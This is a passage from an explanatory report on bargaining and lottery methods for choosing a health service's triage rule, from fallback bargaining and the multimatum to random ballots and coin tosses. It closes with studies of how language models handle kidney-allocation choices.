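Their alternative, the rational compromise, first removes every option that either party likes less than the default, then applies fallback bargaining to the rest. In this example, only option 5 and the default remain, because the second party likes every other option less than the default. Option 5, the second party's favourite, therefore wins.

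A more attractive default can also change the result when several acceptable options remain. If the second party's ranking is 5, 4, 3, default, 2, 1, fallback bargaining still selects option 3. The rational compromise now applies only to 3, 4, 5 and the default, and it selects option 4. Moving the default up the second party's ranking therefore helps that party, even though its ranking of the five options hasn't changed. A more attractive default can help a party in the same way when bargaining is over utilities.

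With present practice as the default, both methods select C from the triage rules, since only C is better than Q for both groups.

Brams and Kilgour consider a version in which each party can mark the point in its ranking below which it would prefer no agreement. The outcome can then be "impasse", so a health service that uses this version still needs a default.

### What singles out fallback bargaining

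Kıbrıs and Sertel prove that fallback bargaining, which they call the unanimity compromise, is the only rule that treats the two parties alike, ignores the names of the options, and satisfies three further conditions.

- **Pareto optimality.** Nash also required this.
- **Monotonicity.** This is a weaker form of Nagahisa and Tanaka's condition. If each party prefers every added option to the winner it likes least, then each party's least-liked winner must improve.
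- **Preference replacement invariance.** Suppose the least-liked winner has the same place in both rankings. One party can then rank its most-liked winner above more options without affecting the result, as long as the same options stay below any other winner.

The rational compromise can violate the last condition, as it did when the default moved up the second party's ranking. It satisfies the condition when neither party ranks any option below the default. Kıbrıs and Sertel conclude that only these two compromise rules satisfy their basic set of properties.

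De Clippel and Eliaz reach the same rule by starting with one person who judges options by two criteria, such as someone choosing between a flat close to work and one near better schools. They treat the criteria as two selves that bargain with each other, and add that the same analysis applies to two separate people.

Their conditions come partly from experiments on consumer choice. When people are evenly split between options A and B, they tend to favour A after a third option is added that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. People also tend to choose an option more often when a more extreme one makes it look like the middle of the range, which is called the compromise effect.

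The theorem is about how the winners change when the list of options changes but the parties' rankings stay fixed. Fallback bargaining is the only rule that treats all parties alike and all options alike, depends only on how the parties rank the listed options, and meets the following conditions.

- Every winner is Pareto optimal.
- If someone adds an option that is worse for both parties than some current winner, the new winners are exactly the old winners that are better than it for both parties.
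- If two options tie, no other option lies between them in both parties' rankings.
- If someone removes an option that isn't the only winner, at least one of the old winners still wins.
- If two options tie and removing some losing option would eliminate one of them, removing some losing option would also eliminate the other.

De Clippel and Eliaz also identify patterns in the choices made from different lists that would show that two parties, or two selves, decide this way. An observer who sees only those choices could then work out much of both rankings, but not which party holds which.

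These theorems support fallback bargaining more strongly as a description of how people choose than as a fair rule. The attraction effect is well documented among shoppers, but a patient might reasonably ask why adding a bad triage rule should help the group whose favourite it resembles.

### When the referee does not know the rankings

Fallback bargaining relies on honest reports, but a party can sometimes do better by lying. Suppose the health service is considering A, B and a bad rule D. The first group ranks them A, B, D and the second ranks them B, A, D. If both are honest, A and B tie in the second round. If the first group pretends to prefer D to B, only A is acceptable to both groups in that round. But if the second group also pretends to prefer D to A, D wins and both groups get their worst outcome.

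Brams and Kilgour compare this to a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. They think the danger may deter people from lying, especially when neither side knows much about the other's preferences.

A referee can also set rules for a negotiation and let the parties pursue their own interests. The results below concern subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither party could gain at any stage by changing its plan while the other kept to its own. The parties usually need to know each other's preferences to find such an equilibrium, but the referee doesn't.

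#### Alternating offers

*Finite Alternating-Move Arbitration Schemes and the Equal Area Solution* (Anbarci, 2006) starts with a method people use to choose an arbitrator, in which two parties take turns crossing names off a list until one is left. Anbarci shows that adding "bad" names can change the result. He then compares this method with another in which the parties take turns making offers. If one party refuses an offer, neither can make it again. If they refuse every option but one, they must adopt that one.

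With A, B and C on the list and the first group starting, the first group can work out each possible offer in advance.

- If it offers A, the second group refuses. The second group then has to offer B or C, and the first group can get C either way, by refusing B or accepting C.
- If it offers C, the second group accepts. Refusing would leave A and B, and the first group could then get A.
- If it offers B, the second group accepts at once.

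The first group can therefore get C but not A. Hazon and colleagues prove that the equilibrium result is always one of the winners under the rational compromise. They assume that both parties prefer any agreement to none, so the rational compromise is the same as fallback bargaining here. They also give a strategy that a computer can work out in time proportional to the number of options.

A party that knows nothing about the other's preferences can still keep out some of its least favourite options, one for each offer it can refuse. With an odd number m of options, each party can refuse (m − 1)/2 offers before only one option is left. With an even number, the party that starts can refuse m/2 − 1 and the other can refuse m/2. To do this, a party counts how many more offers it could refuse, sets aside that many of its worst remaining options, and offers or accepts only the others.

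When the number of options is even, the party that responds first has an advantage. If the two parties rank four options in opposite orders, two options tie as winners and the first party gets the one it prefers. If the only options are A and B, the first party gets its favourite, so whoever chooses which group starts also determines the triage rule.

Anbarci finds that adding bad options doesn't change the outcome of alternating offers, but can change the outcome of crossing off names. However, an extra option can still matter in alternating offers by changing which group has the advantage. Suppose the options are A and B and the first group starts, so the second group gets B. If D is added, and both groups like it least, the first group can offer D. The second group refuses it and has to make the next offer, so the first group can get A.

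Hazon and colleagues tested alternating offers with 150 people, who negotiated over which of seven cities should host a company retreat. The researchers assigned each participant a ranking of the cities and let both sides see each other's rankings. The ten pairs of rankings ranged from identical to opposite.

When people negotiated with one another, the equilibrium city was the most common result for eight of the ten pairs of rankings. For the other two, it came second to another city that the rational compromise also selects. People rarely followed the equilibrium strategy, though. They made 2.2 offers on average, instead of the seven that equilibrium play would have taken.

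Another 50 participants faced a program that followed the equilibrium strategy. In seven of the ten cases, the program's average result was 0.3 to 1.1 places better in the ranking than people's had been in the same role. In one case, human pairs agreed on Buenos Aires, the equilibrium result, in 30 of 46 negotiations. People facing the program reached it in only 10 of 47, while 29 ended in London, the program's top-ranked city. Some people offered Buenos Aires too early, which allowed the program to refuse it and remove it from the list.

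These results are encouraging for two ordinary negotiators who can see each other's rankings. But if one group of patients has better negotiating software than the other, the same rules for both sides may not produce a fair result.

#### Shortlists

In another family of procedures, one group proposes a shortlist of k options and the other picks from it. The size of the shortlist determines which group has more power. Suppose the first group proposes the shortlist and ranks the options A, C, B, while the second group ranks them B, C, A. If k is 1, the first group proposes A and gets it. If k is 3, the second group picks B. If k is 2, the first group's best shortlist is A and C, and the second group picks C.

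More generally, if two parties rank the options in opposite orders, the proposer lists its top k options and the other party picks the proposer's kth choice. With five options, k = 3 gives the middle one, the same option that fallback bargaining selects.

A referee who doesn't know the rankings may not know which shortlist length k would be fair. *Compromising on Compromise Rules* (Barberà and Coelho, 2020) presents three procedures in which the parties' moves determine who proposes the shortlist and how long it is. If both parties know each other's preferences, the equilibrium result is always one of the winners under fallback bargaining. There may be two such winners if there is a tie, and the theorem doesn't cover parties who are guessing at each other's rankings.

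#### The multimatum

Echenique and Núñez propose a shorter procedure, which they call the multimatum. The first party offers a set of outcomes. The second party either picks one or rejects the set and offers another at least as large. The first party must then pick from that second set.

The size requirement gives the first party a reason to be generous. Suppose the service can set its triage rule anywhere from 0, where only expected benefit counts, to 1, where only severity counts. The first group wants 0 and the second wants 1.

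If the first group offers every setting from 0 to 0.3, the best setting the second group can get by accepting is 0.3. The second group can instead reject the offer and propose every setting from 0.7 to 1, a set of the same size. The first group would then pick 0.7. To avoid this, the first group has to offer every setting from 0 to 0.5. The second group can get 0.5 by accepting and can't do better by rejecting, so the service sets the dial to 0.5.

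Echenique and Núñez rate an outcome for each party by the fraction of all outcomes that the party likes no better than that one. Their compromise is an outcome that makes the smaller of the two parties' fractions as large as possible, as fallback bargaining does with scores on a list. They prove that the equilibrium outcomes of the multimatum are exactly these compromises, provided that neither party's preferences have a local peak there. At such a compromise, the two fractions are equal and at least half.

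The theorem assumes a continuum of outcomes, each with a size of zero. A choice among A, B and C doesn't meet this condition, but a choice among lotteries over them does. Echenique and Núñez therefore apply the multimatum to two people who have agreed to use a lottery over three options but disagree about the probabilities.

The possible lotteries form a triangle with one option at each corner, and the size of a set of lotteries is its area. Suppose the corners are A, B and a third option that is nobody's favourite. Each group's favourite option is worth 1 to it, and its least favourite is worth 0. If the third option is worth m to the first group and n to the second, both below a half, then every Pareto optimal lottery uses only A and B.

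If A has probability p, and p is at least m and at most 1 − n, the fraction of lotteries that are at least as good for the first group is (1 − p)²/(1 − m). For the second group it is p²/(1 − n). The compromise makes these fractions equal, so

p/(1 − p) = √((1 − n)/(1 − m)).

If the third option is W, then m and n are both 0.4, and the compromise is an even chance of A or B, which both groups prefer to W. If it is C, then m and n are both 0.6, which the formula doesn't cover, and the compromise is C itself. The multimatum therefore leads to different outcomes for C and W, although the groups rank them alike relative to A and B, because the groups' choices among lotteries reveal how strongly they feel.

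The referee only has to measure areas, but the parties would have to reason about regions of a triangle and know each other's preferences. Echenique and Núñez suggest experiments as future work and expect that extending the method to more than two parties would be difficult.

### More than two groups

Brams and Kilgour's fallback bargaining can include any number of parties, but it protects each of them less as their number grows. If three groups rank the rules A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, no rule is acceptable to all of them until the third round, when all three rules tie. Whichever rule the service adopts, some group gets its last choice.

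The method can also give a single person great power. Suppose each of 100 patients counts as a party. If 99 rank the rules A, C, B and one ranks them B, C, A, then C wins in the second round. Brams and Kilgour note that the winner may not be the option that a majority ranks first.

Hervé Moulin, an economist who works on fair division and voting, proposed a veto that grows with a group's size. If there are n people and m options, a group of t people can block

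⌈mt/n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With three triage rules, the one dissenting patient can block ⌈0.03⌉ − 1 = 0 of them. The other 99 can block ⌈2.97⌉ − 1 = 2, so they can ensure that A wins.

Subtracting one guarantees that at least one option is left to adopt. Each group can block fewer than mt/n options, so if the population divides into separate groups and each blocks as many as it can, they block fewer than m in total.

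The number of options a group can block depends on its share of the population and the length of the list.

| Options | A tenth of the people | A third | Half | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 20 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 13 |

A group can block an option only if its share of the population is greater than 1/m, where m is the number of options. If two groups of equal size face three options, A, B and C, each can block ⌈3/2⌉ − 1 = 1 of them. If the first group blocks B and the second blocks A, C remains. With only two options, each group can block ⌈2/2⌉ − 1 = 0, so the veto protects neither, and only a majority could block anything.

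The proportional veto is therefore most useful when a committee is choosing among dozens of candidates. It doesn't help a minority of patients when the service is deciding between two triage rules. Even with a longer list, the members of a group have to agree on what to block, and some may dread an option that others hardly mind.

### Who writes the list

All these methods depend on which options are on the list. With only A and B, fallback bargaining leaves a tie. Suppose the second group nominates B′, a slightly worse copy of B. The first group now ranks the options A, B, B′ and the second ranks them B, B′, A, so fallback bargaining picks B, the only option in both groups' top two.

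| Option | Score from the first group | Score from the second group | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B′ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding B′, a copy of B that both groups like less than B, breaks the tie between A and B, and B wins. The first group could restore the tie by nominating a worse copy of A, and the second could then break it again with another copy of B. The proportional veto has the same weakness. With A, B and B′, each group can block one rule, so the first blocks B′, the second blocks A, and B is left. If the default stays fixed, adding a losing option never changes which rule has the highest Nash product.

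One remedy, as with the anti-utopia point, is to remove any option that is worse for both parties than another option. But this can change the winner even if nobody has tried to manipulate the list. In another example from Kıbrıs and Sertel, the first party ranks five options 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the second ranks them 3, 5, 4, 2, 1. Fallback bargaining selects option 3, the second party's favourite. Both parties prefer 3 to 4 and 5, so the remedy removes 4 and 5. The rankings become 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1, and option 2 wins.

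It isn't obvious which result is fairer. Options 4 and 5 seem irrelevant because nobody would adopt them, but they are also evidence that option 3 is far from the worst outcome for the first party. The strength of that evidence depends on how the options got onto the list. Anbarci proves that the equilibrium results of alternating offers approach a fixed point as the number of options grows, if the options are spread evenly over the utilities that the parties could get. The proof gives no such assurance about a list of three options that the parties nominated themselves.

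Removing inferior options also doesn't stop a party from nominating a biased "compromise". Suppose the second group proposes a version of B worth (0.1, 9.9). The first group slightly prefers this version to B, and the second group slightly prefers B. Both groups rank the new version second out of three, so it wins alone. De Clippel and Eliaz acknowledge that under a method based only on rankings, any option between two others counts as a compromise, even if it seems much closer to one of them.

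Their condition on removing options does limit the effect of a single nomination. When one option is added, either at least one of the old winners still wins or the new option is the only winner. This helps the first group here very little, because the new option is nearly the same as B.

The multimatum avoids counting options, but someone has to decide how to measure the size of a set. Echenique and Núñez show that a suitable measure can make the compromise almost any Pareto optimal outcome that gives neither party its ideal. Even with area as the measure, an option that the lottery never selects can affect the probabilities. If the third option is present practice, Q, instead of W, m is 0.4, n is 0.1, and A's probability is about 55 per cent. The first group gains because it minds Q less. More of the possible lotteries are fairly good for it, so it needs a better lottery to rank as high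 among them.

Brams and Kilgour think fallback bargaining is practical if someone can generate a set of "reasonable" alternatives. For a health service, generating that set may be harder than running the procedure. The service could let each group nominate the same number of rules, then merge near-duplicates and close the list before anyone submits a ranking. But someone would still have to decide which rules are near-duplicates, and rankings don't show how similar the rules are. If the AI system drafts the list, its designers hold this power, even when every patient's ranking is honest.

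## Settling the choice by lottery

If the list contains only rules A and B, both the Nash rule without lotteries and fallback bargaining end in a tie. The health service can break the tie by tossing a fair coin. The two groups have the same prospects before the toss, but afterwards one has its favourite rule and the other has the rule it likes least.

### Equal chances and unequal results

Economists judge a lottery either ex ante, by people's prospects before the draw, or ex post, by what they have after it. The toss is worth (5, 5) ex ante and either (10, 0) or (0, 10) ex post. The weaker compromise W is worth (4, 4) both ex ante and ex post.

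The Nash product ranks the toss above or below W depending on when the service calculates it. With the default at (0, 0), the products are as follows.

| | Product of expected utilities | Product after the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 × 5 = 25 | 10 × 0 = 0 |
| W | 4 × 4 = 16 | 16 |
| C | 6 × 6 = 36 | 36 |

Nash's theory uses expected utilities, so it takes the ex ante view. The economist Peter Diamond gave a well-known defence of that view in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a short reply to John Harsanyi. Harsanyi had argued that a society should rank lotteries by the sum of people's expected utilities. A, B and the toss all have a sum of 10, so on Harsanyi's view the service has no reason to toss a coin rather than adopt A. Diamond disagreed. He preferred tossing a coin between two people to giving the benefit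 to one of them for certain, because the toss gives the other person "a fair shake".

In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome gives a reason why a chance should matter. He distinguishes people's claims to a good, which are duties owed to them in particular, from other reasons for giving it to them, such as the benefit to society. He holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to one kidney, throwing it away would treat them equally but waste the kidney. A lottery gives the kidney to one of them, but the other has at least had a chance of getting it, which Broome considers a surrogate for satisfying the claim. Some unfairness remains, but less than if a doctor had picked one of them.

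On this account, a coin toss with even odds is fair only if the claims are about equal, and other considerations can outweigh fairness. If the service learned that rule A would save many more lives than rule B, it would have a strong reason to adopt A without a toss.

The obvious objection is that people who lose the lottery gain nothing from having had a chance to win. If A wins the coin toss, a patient who would have been treated sooner under B waits as long as if a manager had imposed A.

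When A and B are the only options, however, the objection applies equally to every way of choosing. One group will get 0 whatever the service does, and after a toss the service at least has an answer if that group asks why its view counted for less. A lottery also keeps bad reasons, such as lobbying or a manager's sympathy for one side, out of the decision. This benefit doesn't depend on treating a chance as a small share of the prize.

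The objection is stronger when W is available, because the loser could then have had 4. Both groups prefer the toss to W beforehand, but the loser will wish afterwards that the service had chosen W. Suppose a designer who cares about both moments scores each plan by the utility of the worse-off group, with a weight of v on prospects and 1 − v on results. The toss scores 5v, because the loser's result is 0, and W scores 4, so the toss beats W only if v is above 0.8. C scores 6 and beats the toss for any v.

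### Why a random ballot draws honest answers

The service can ask every patient to name one option on a ballot, then draw one ballot at random and adopt the option on it. This method, called a random dictator lottery, gives larger groups a larger chance of getting their choice.

Nobody can gain by lying about which option they prefer. A ballot affects the result only if the service draws it, and then it alone determines the result. Since the chance of drawing a ballot doesn't depend on which option is written on it, each person does best to name their real favourite, whatever they expect others to do.

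The Nash solution lacks this property. Suppose the default is (0, 0), the service allows lotteries, and the second group reports its utilities honestly. If the first group claims that C is worth 4.5 to it instead of 6, the solution becomes A with probability 1/11 and C otherwise. That lottery is really worth about 6.4 to the first group and 5.5 to the second, whereas each would have received 6 if the first group had been honest.

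In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), the philosopher Allan Gibbard studied rules that turn people's rankings into a lottery over the options. He showed that if ranking the options honestly is always best for everyone, the rule must be a random mixture of two types of rule. In one type, a single person's ranking determines the result. In the other, only two options, fixed in advance, can win.

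Another kind of lottery draws two options from the list and holds a vote between them. Voters have no reason to lie when there are only two options, but the draw may pick a poor pair. If it picks B and present practice, Q, the groups disagree, and a tie-break could select Q even though both prefer C to Q. Gibbard showed that with three or more options, random dictatorship is the only rule that gives voters no reason to lie and never selects an option that everyone likes less than another.

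The lottery encourages honest answers, but it can rule out a compromise. In the triage example, one group names A and the other names B, so C has no chance of winning, although both groups prefer it to the toss between A and B.

The loss from using a random ballot grows with the number of groups. If five groups of equal size each value their own favourite at 10 and the others' favourites at 0, a random ballot gives each group an expected value of only 2. A compromise worth 6 to everyone would be better for all of them, but the ballot could never select it because it is no group's favourite.

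### A consensus vote with a random fallback

In *Some Chance for Consensus* (2012), Jobst Heitzig and Forest Simmons proposed a fix that keeps the random ballot but gives voters a way to avoid it.

1. Each voter names two options, a proposed consensus and a fallback.
2. If every voter proposes the same consensus, the service adopts it.
3. Otherwise, the service draws one ballot at random and adopts the fallback on it.

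*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) calls this method Full Consensus / Random Ballot. The paper treats the fallback as a statement of the voter's favorite option and the proposed consensus as a strategic choice.

Suppose each triage group has one ballot, and the second group proposes C. If the first group also proposes C, it gets 6. If it proposes anything else, there is no consensus, and the fallback lottery is worth 5 to it. Proposing C is therefore its best reply, and the same reasoning applies to the second group. With W in place of C, agreeing is worth 4 and refusing 5, so both groups refuse and the service tosses the coin.

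More generally, suppose stakeholder j has probability w_j of having its ballot drawn, and f_j is its favourite. Proposing a compromise x is an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing their own ballot, if for every stakeholder i

u_i(x) ≥ w₁u_i(f₁) + w₂u_i(f₂) + … + w_nu_i(f_n).

The right-hand side is what the random ballot is worth to i. For C, the condition is 6 ≥ 10w₁ for the first group and 6 ≥ 10w₂ for the second, so each weight has to be between 0.4 and 0.6. C is the weighted Nash solution from a default of (0, 0) within the same limits, but here the service doesn't need to know anyone's utilities, because each group only has to know whether it prefers C to the lottery.

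This equilibrium isn't the only one. If the first group proposes A and the second proposes B, neither can create a consensus on C by changing its own ballot, so both may keep their proposals. But a group risks nothing by proposing C, because if the other group proposes something else, the fallback lottery takes place as it would have anyway.

Coordination is harder when there are several good compromises. Suppose the list also includes a rule worth 5.5 to the first group and 7 to the second. The first group proposes C and the second proposes the new rule. Without a consensus, they get the coin toss, which is worse for both groups than either proposal.

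*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* describes a variant that adds ratings to the ballot. The service draws one voter's proposed consensus and uses the ratings to check whether everyone prefers it to the fallback lottery. If everyone does, the proposal wins. Otherwise, the lottery takes place. In the example, both proposals pass, so each wins half the time. The groups' expected utilities are 5.75 and 6.5 instead of 5 each.

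Ratings can also bring back a reason to lie, because each proposal now has to beat a fallback that the voters themselves determine. Suppose the list contains A, B, C, a lopsided compromise worth 8 to the first group and 3 to the second, and a harsh rule worth 9 to the first and −10 to the second. If the first group honestly names A as its fallback, the lottery is worth 5 to the second group, so the second group rejects the lopsided compromise. If the first group names the harsh rule instead, the lottery is worth 0 to the second group, and the lopsided compromise passes. If the first group proposes that compromise while the second still proposes C, each has an equal chance of being chosen. The first group then averages 7 instead of the 6 it would get if both proposed C, and the second group's average falls to 4.5.

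Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as the number of voters grows, and a single refusal is enough to return the decision to the random ballot. If each of 100 patients independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting C, the chance that all accept it is about 37 per cent.

Heitzig and Simmons's later rules therefore allow partial consensus. Under one, voters can promise to approve a compromise if enough others do. The service then draws one ballot at random and, from the options that voter approves, adopts the one with the most approvals overall. If 99 patients approve C and one approves only A, C wins with probability 0.99 and A with probability 0.01. The patient who refuses keeps the influence of one ballot in a random draw but can't veto the compromise.

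### What the service cannot learn about strength of feeling

A consensus vote with a random fallback can miss compromises that are good overall. Suppose the compromise is worth 9 to the first group and 4 to the second. Its total is 13, compared with 10 for the toss, but the second group prefers the toss and votes against the compromise. If the service can treat the groups' points as comparable, it has reason to adopt the compromise anyway. However, only the groups know how much they value it.

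In *Efficient Compromising* (2009), Tilman Börgers and Peter Postl model two people who know that they rank three options in opposite orders. Each person values the best option at 1, the worst at 0, and the middle one at an amount only that person knows. Choosing the middle option as a compromise is efficient exactly when the two private values add up to more than 1. Börgers and Postl found that no rule that gives people a reason to be honest always makes the efficient decision.

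A simple case, on the report's scale from 0 to 10, shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the service asks each group for its value, adopts the compromise if the answers total at least 10, and tosses a coin otherwise. Each group's true value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the other group answers honestly. A group with a true value of t that reports r gets the compromise with probability r/10, so its expected utility is

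(r/10) × t + (1 − r/10) × 5 = 5 + (r/10)(t − 5).

This is largest at r = 10 if t is above 5, and at r = 0 if t is below 5. So a group that slightly prefers the compromise claims to love it, and one that slightly prefers the toss claims that the compromise is worthless. These claims show only whether each group's t is above or below 5, which a consensus vote would have revealed anyway.

A rule could also make the probabilities of A and B depend on the answers, so that a group would have to give up some chance of its favourite to claim a strong preference for the compromise. Börgers and Postl's result covers such rules too. Payments could also discourage exaggeration, but their model excludes money.

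The loss from using the simple consensus vote may be modest. Under the same assumptions about the groups' values, a compromise is worthwhile half the time, and both groups accept it a quarter of the time. The worthwhile compromises they fail to agree on tend to be the less valuable ones. Compared with always tossing a coin, choosing with perfect knowledge of the groups' values would raise their total utility by about 1.67 points on average. The consensus vote raises it by 1.25 points, three quarters of that gain.

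### Keeping to the result

The loser of a draw has a reason to reopen the matter, and political scientists have examined the same problem in war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One possible answer is that they can't divide what they are fighting over, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because one state can compensate the other, or they can take turns or draw lots.

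Robert Powell develops the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War over an indivisible prize is a kind of lottery that also harms both sides. Suppose the prize is worth 10, each side has an even chance of winning, and each loses 2 by fighting, whatever the outcome. War is then worth 3 to each side on average and a coin toss is worth 5, so both should prefer the toss. But a side that has lost the toss gets 0 if it accepts the result, and can still expect 3 from fighting. The obstacle to peace is that neither side can commit to accepting a loss in the toss.

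The triage groups face a milder version of this problem. Suppose the loser of the toss can force a second and final toss through a legal campaign that takes 2 points from each group. The loser will do so, because its expected utility is then 3, compared with 0 if it accepts the result. The winner's expected utility also becomes 3, so a toss that the loser can reopen is worth less than W. A group that has 4 under W has no reason to start a campaign that would leave it with an expected 3.

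A service that can't make a toss binding may therefore do better to adopt W, even though a binding toss would be better for both groups. In this example, the toss is safe without further enforcement only if a campaign costs the losing group at least 5.

People sometimes follow a coin toss that isn't binding. *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny* (2020) describes an online study by the economist Steven Levitt, in which people who were undecided about something, such as whether to make a change in their lives, saw a virtual coin toss. Two and six months later, those whose toss came up in favor of a change were more likely to have made one than those whose toss came up against it. But these were personal decisions, in which no opponent won at their expense.

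#### When the decision-maker wants to draw again

A decision-maker who values fair chances may also be tempted to reopen the draw, even if nobody can force it to. The economist Mark Machina gives an example in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either outright. Benjamin gets her to put this preference in writing. When he loses the toss, he shows her the statement and demands another toss, because she wrote that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat.

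Machina expects the mother to reply, "You had your chance." She is being consistent, because Benjamin has already borne the risk of losing, which is part of what makes it fair for Abigail to have the treat.

A badly specified AI system could be misled by Benjamin's argument. Suppose the triage system always chooses the option with the largest product of expected utilities from that moment on, with only A and B available and a default of (0, 0). It tosses a coin and gets A. Adopting A now has a product of 10 × 0 = 0, while another toss has a product of 5 × 5 = 25, so it tosses again. The same calculation favors another toss after every result, so the system never adopts a rule.

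A system that maximises the sum of utilities avoids the loop of repeated draws, but it has no reason to hold a draw at all. To hold one draw for the sake of fairness and then stop, a system has to choose its whole plan before the draw and carry it out without recalculating.

#### What makes a draw binding

Whoever carries out the draw, whether a person or a machine, needs more than an intention to respect it.

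- **Terms fixed beforehand.** The service publishes the options, their probabilities and the way a random number will determine the winner. Nobody can then reinterpret the number after seeing it.
- **A source of chance that neither side controls.** For example, each group can seal a 0 or a 1 in an envelope, with A winning if the numbers match and B winning if they don't. If either group picks its number by a fair coin toss, the result is fair whatever the other does. The service must also say in advance what happens if a group refuses to open its envelope.
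- **A record of a single draw.** Otherwise, an operator could repeat it in secret until the preferred rule wins.
- **No power to run it again.** Neither the system nor its managers should be able to replace the result because they dislike it.
- **Limited grounds for review.** The service must be able to withdraw a rule that turns out to be dangerous, but losing the draw should not count as a reason.

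Machines can meet some of these conditions more easily than people can. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, point out that people find it hard to randomise without a device and may manipulate a coin toss in their own favour. An autonomous system can draw lots immediately, and outside parties can check its code and a record of the result.

Safety reviews need care because the losing group may exaggerate the dangers of the winning rule. The second group would gain 10 points if a successful complaint against A led to B, but only 1 if it led back to present practice. Returning to present practice would therefore give that group much less reason to complain without good cause.

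### Attitudes to chance

Even a draw that meets all these conditions may be unacceptable to the people it affects. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) mentions a Swiss survey about where to put nuclear waste, in which only 26 per cent of respondents found a lottery acceptable. It also describes a New York judge who tossed a coin to choose between a 20-day and a 30-day jail sentence. His critics objected to how he chose the sentence rather than to the sentence itself, and he was formally censured.

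Keren and Teigen ran ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the first, 119 students read about two victims of a car crash and a hospital with one free intensive-care bed. One victim was a woman of 69, and the other was a man of 32 who had caused the crash but had longer to live. Of the students asked to judge the arguments, 59 per cent thought they were equally strong on both sides, but only 17 per cent of those asked what to do chose a coin toss. In a similar experiment about a kidney, 53 per cent thought the arguments were equal and 26 per cent chose the coin.

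This reluctance was weaker when less was at stake. About half the students who had to choose between a play and a concert for two friends accepted a coin toss, slightly more than the share who thought the arguments were equal. It was also weaker when the deadlock was clearer. In another version of the crash scenario, stressing that the two doctors in charge would not change their minds raised support for the coin from 23 to 48 per cent.

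The wording made an even larger difference. Keren and Teigen described the same crash to three groups of students and changed only the name of the third option. Thirty per cent chose it when it was called "toss a coin", 67 per cent when it was called using "a random device", and 78 per cent when it was described as giving both victims an equal chance. Yet when students in a further experiment had to pick a method of random selection, they ranked the coin first for fairness. Many people seem to accept the principle of equal chances but dislike the usual way of applying it.

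Suspicion of bias also makes a coin flip more attractive. In the kidney case, students rated the flip's acceptability at 3.7 out of 10 when the doctor knew neither patient, and at 5.5 when one patient was the doctor's relative. This fits the argument that lotteries are valuable because they keep bad reasons out of the decision.

Bodenschatz and colleagues found more support for chance when a machine makes the draw. In their first experiment, held in a laboratory in Germany, participants earned money by doing a tedious task. One person in each group of four then had to cancel one other member's earnings, cancel those of the remaining two, or let a computer choose between these two options at random. Cancelling one person's earnings does the least damage, while a random draw cancels the earnings of 1.5 people on average. Even so, 46 per cent of the 50 people whose decisions had real effects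 chose the draw, compared with 35 per cent of the 52 who made the choice hypothetically.

In a follow-up with 72 other participants, half gave their highest moral rating to the person who chose at random, and 46 per cent gave it to the person who cancelled only one payment. This suggests that the draw was not just a way to avoid responsibility.

In an online survey in the United States, Bodenschatz and colleagues described a self-driving car that had to kill either one pedestrian or two, and 31 per cent of 389 respondents wanted it to choose at random. Another 372 respondents considered an algorithm that had to send the only available specialist to one of two Covid-19 patients. One patient was younger and the other was more likely to survive, so neither choice was clearly better, and 51 per cent of these respondents wanted the algorithm to choose at random.

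The hospital case is based on Keren and Teigen's kidney case, where half as many people chose to leave the decision to chance. The difference may be partly because a machine was involved, but the the words "random draw" instead of "coin", the pandemic, or the different samples may also explain part of it.

| Study | Decision | Chance option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keren and Teigen | Intensive-care bed | Coin toss | 17% |
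| Keren and Teigen | Kidney | Coin toss | 26% |
| Keren and Teigen | Intensive-care bed, later experiment | Equal chance | 78% |
| Bodenschatz and colleagues | Self-driving car, one death or two | Random draw | 31% |
| Bodenschatz and colleagues | Hospital specialist | Random draw | 51% |

Some people evidently want chance to decide even when they lean towards one option. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), 62 people answered 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, with a coin toss as a third option. They chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30 per cent. Another 60 people answered the same questions without the coin. If everyone who wanted the coin had instead picked a patient at random, about 23 per cent of this second group's votes would have gone to the less popular patient, but only 17 per cent did. If the two groups were otherwise alike, roughly seven in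 ten coin votes came from people who would have backed the more popular patient if they had to choose.

#### Language models and scarce organs

Recent studies have put similar questions to language models, with conflicting results. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When they added the option to "flip a coin", people used it across most of the scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but much less often than people did.

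Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't produce a fair lottery either. When flipping a coin wasn't an option, people chose the less popular patient in 17 per cent of answers. The eight models for which Dickerson and colleagues report this figure did so in 0.2 to 6 per cent.

They also trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of which were to toss a coin. Before training, none of the models chose the coin. Afterwards the models chose it often, but more than 60 per cent of their tosses came in cases where the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had wanted a toss.

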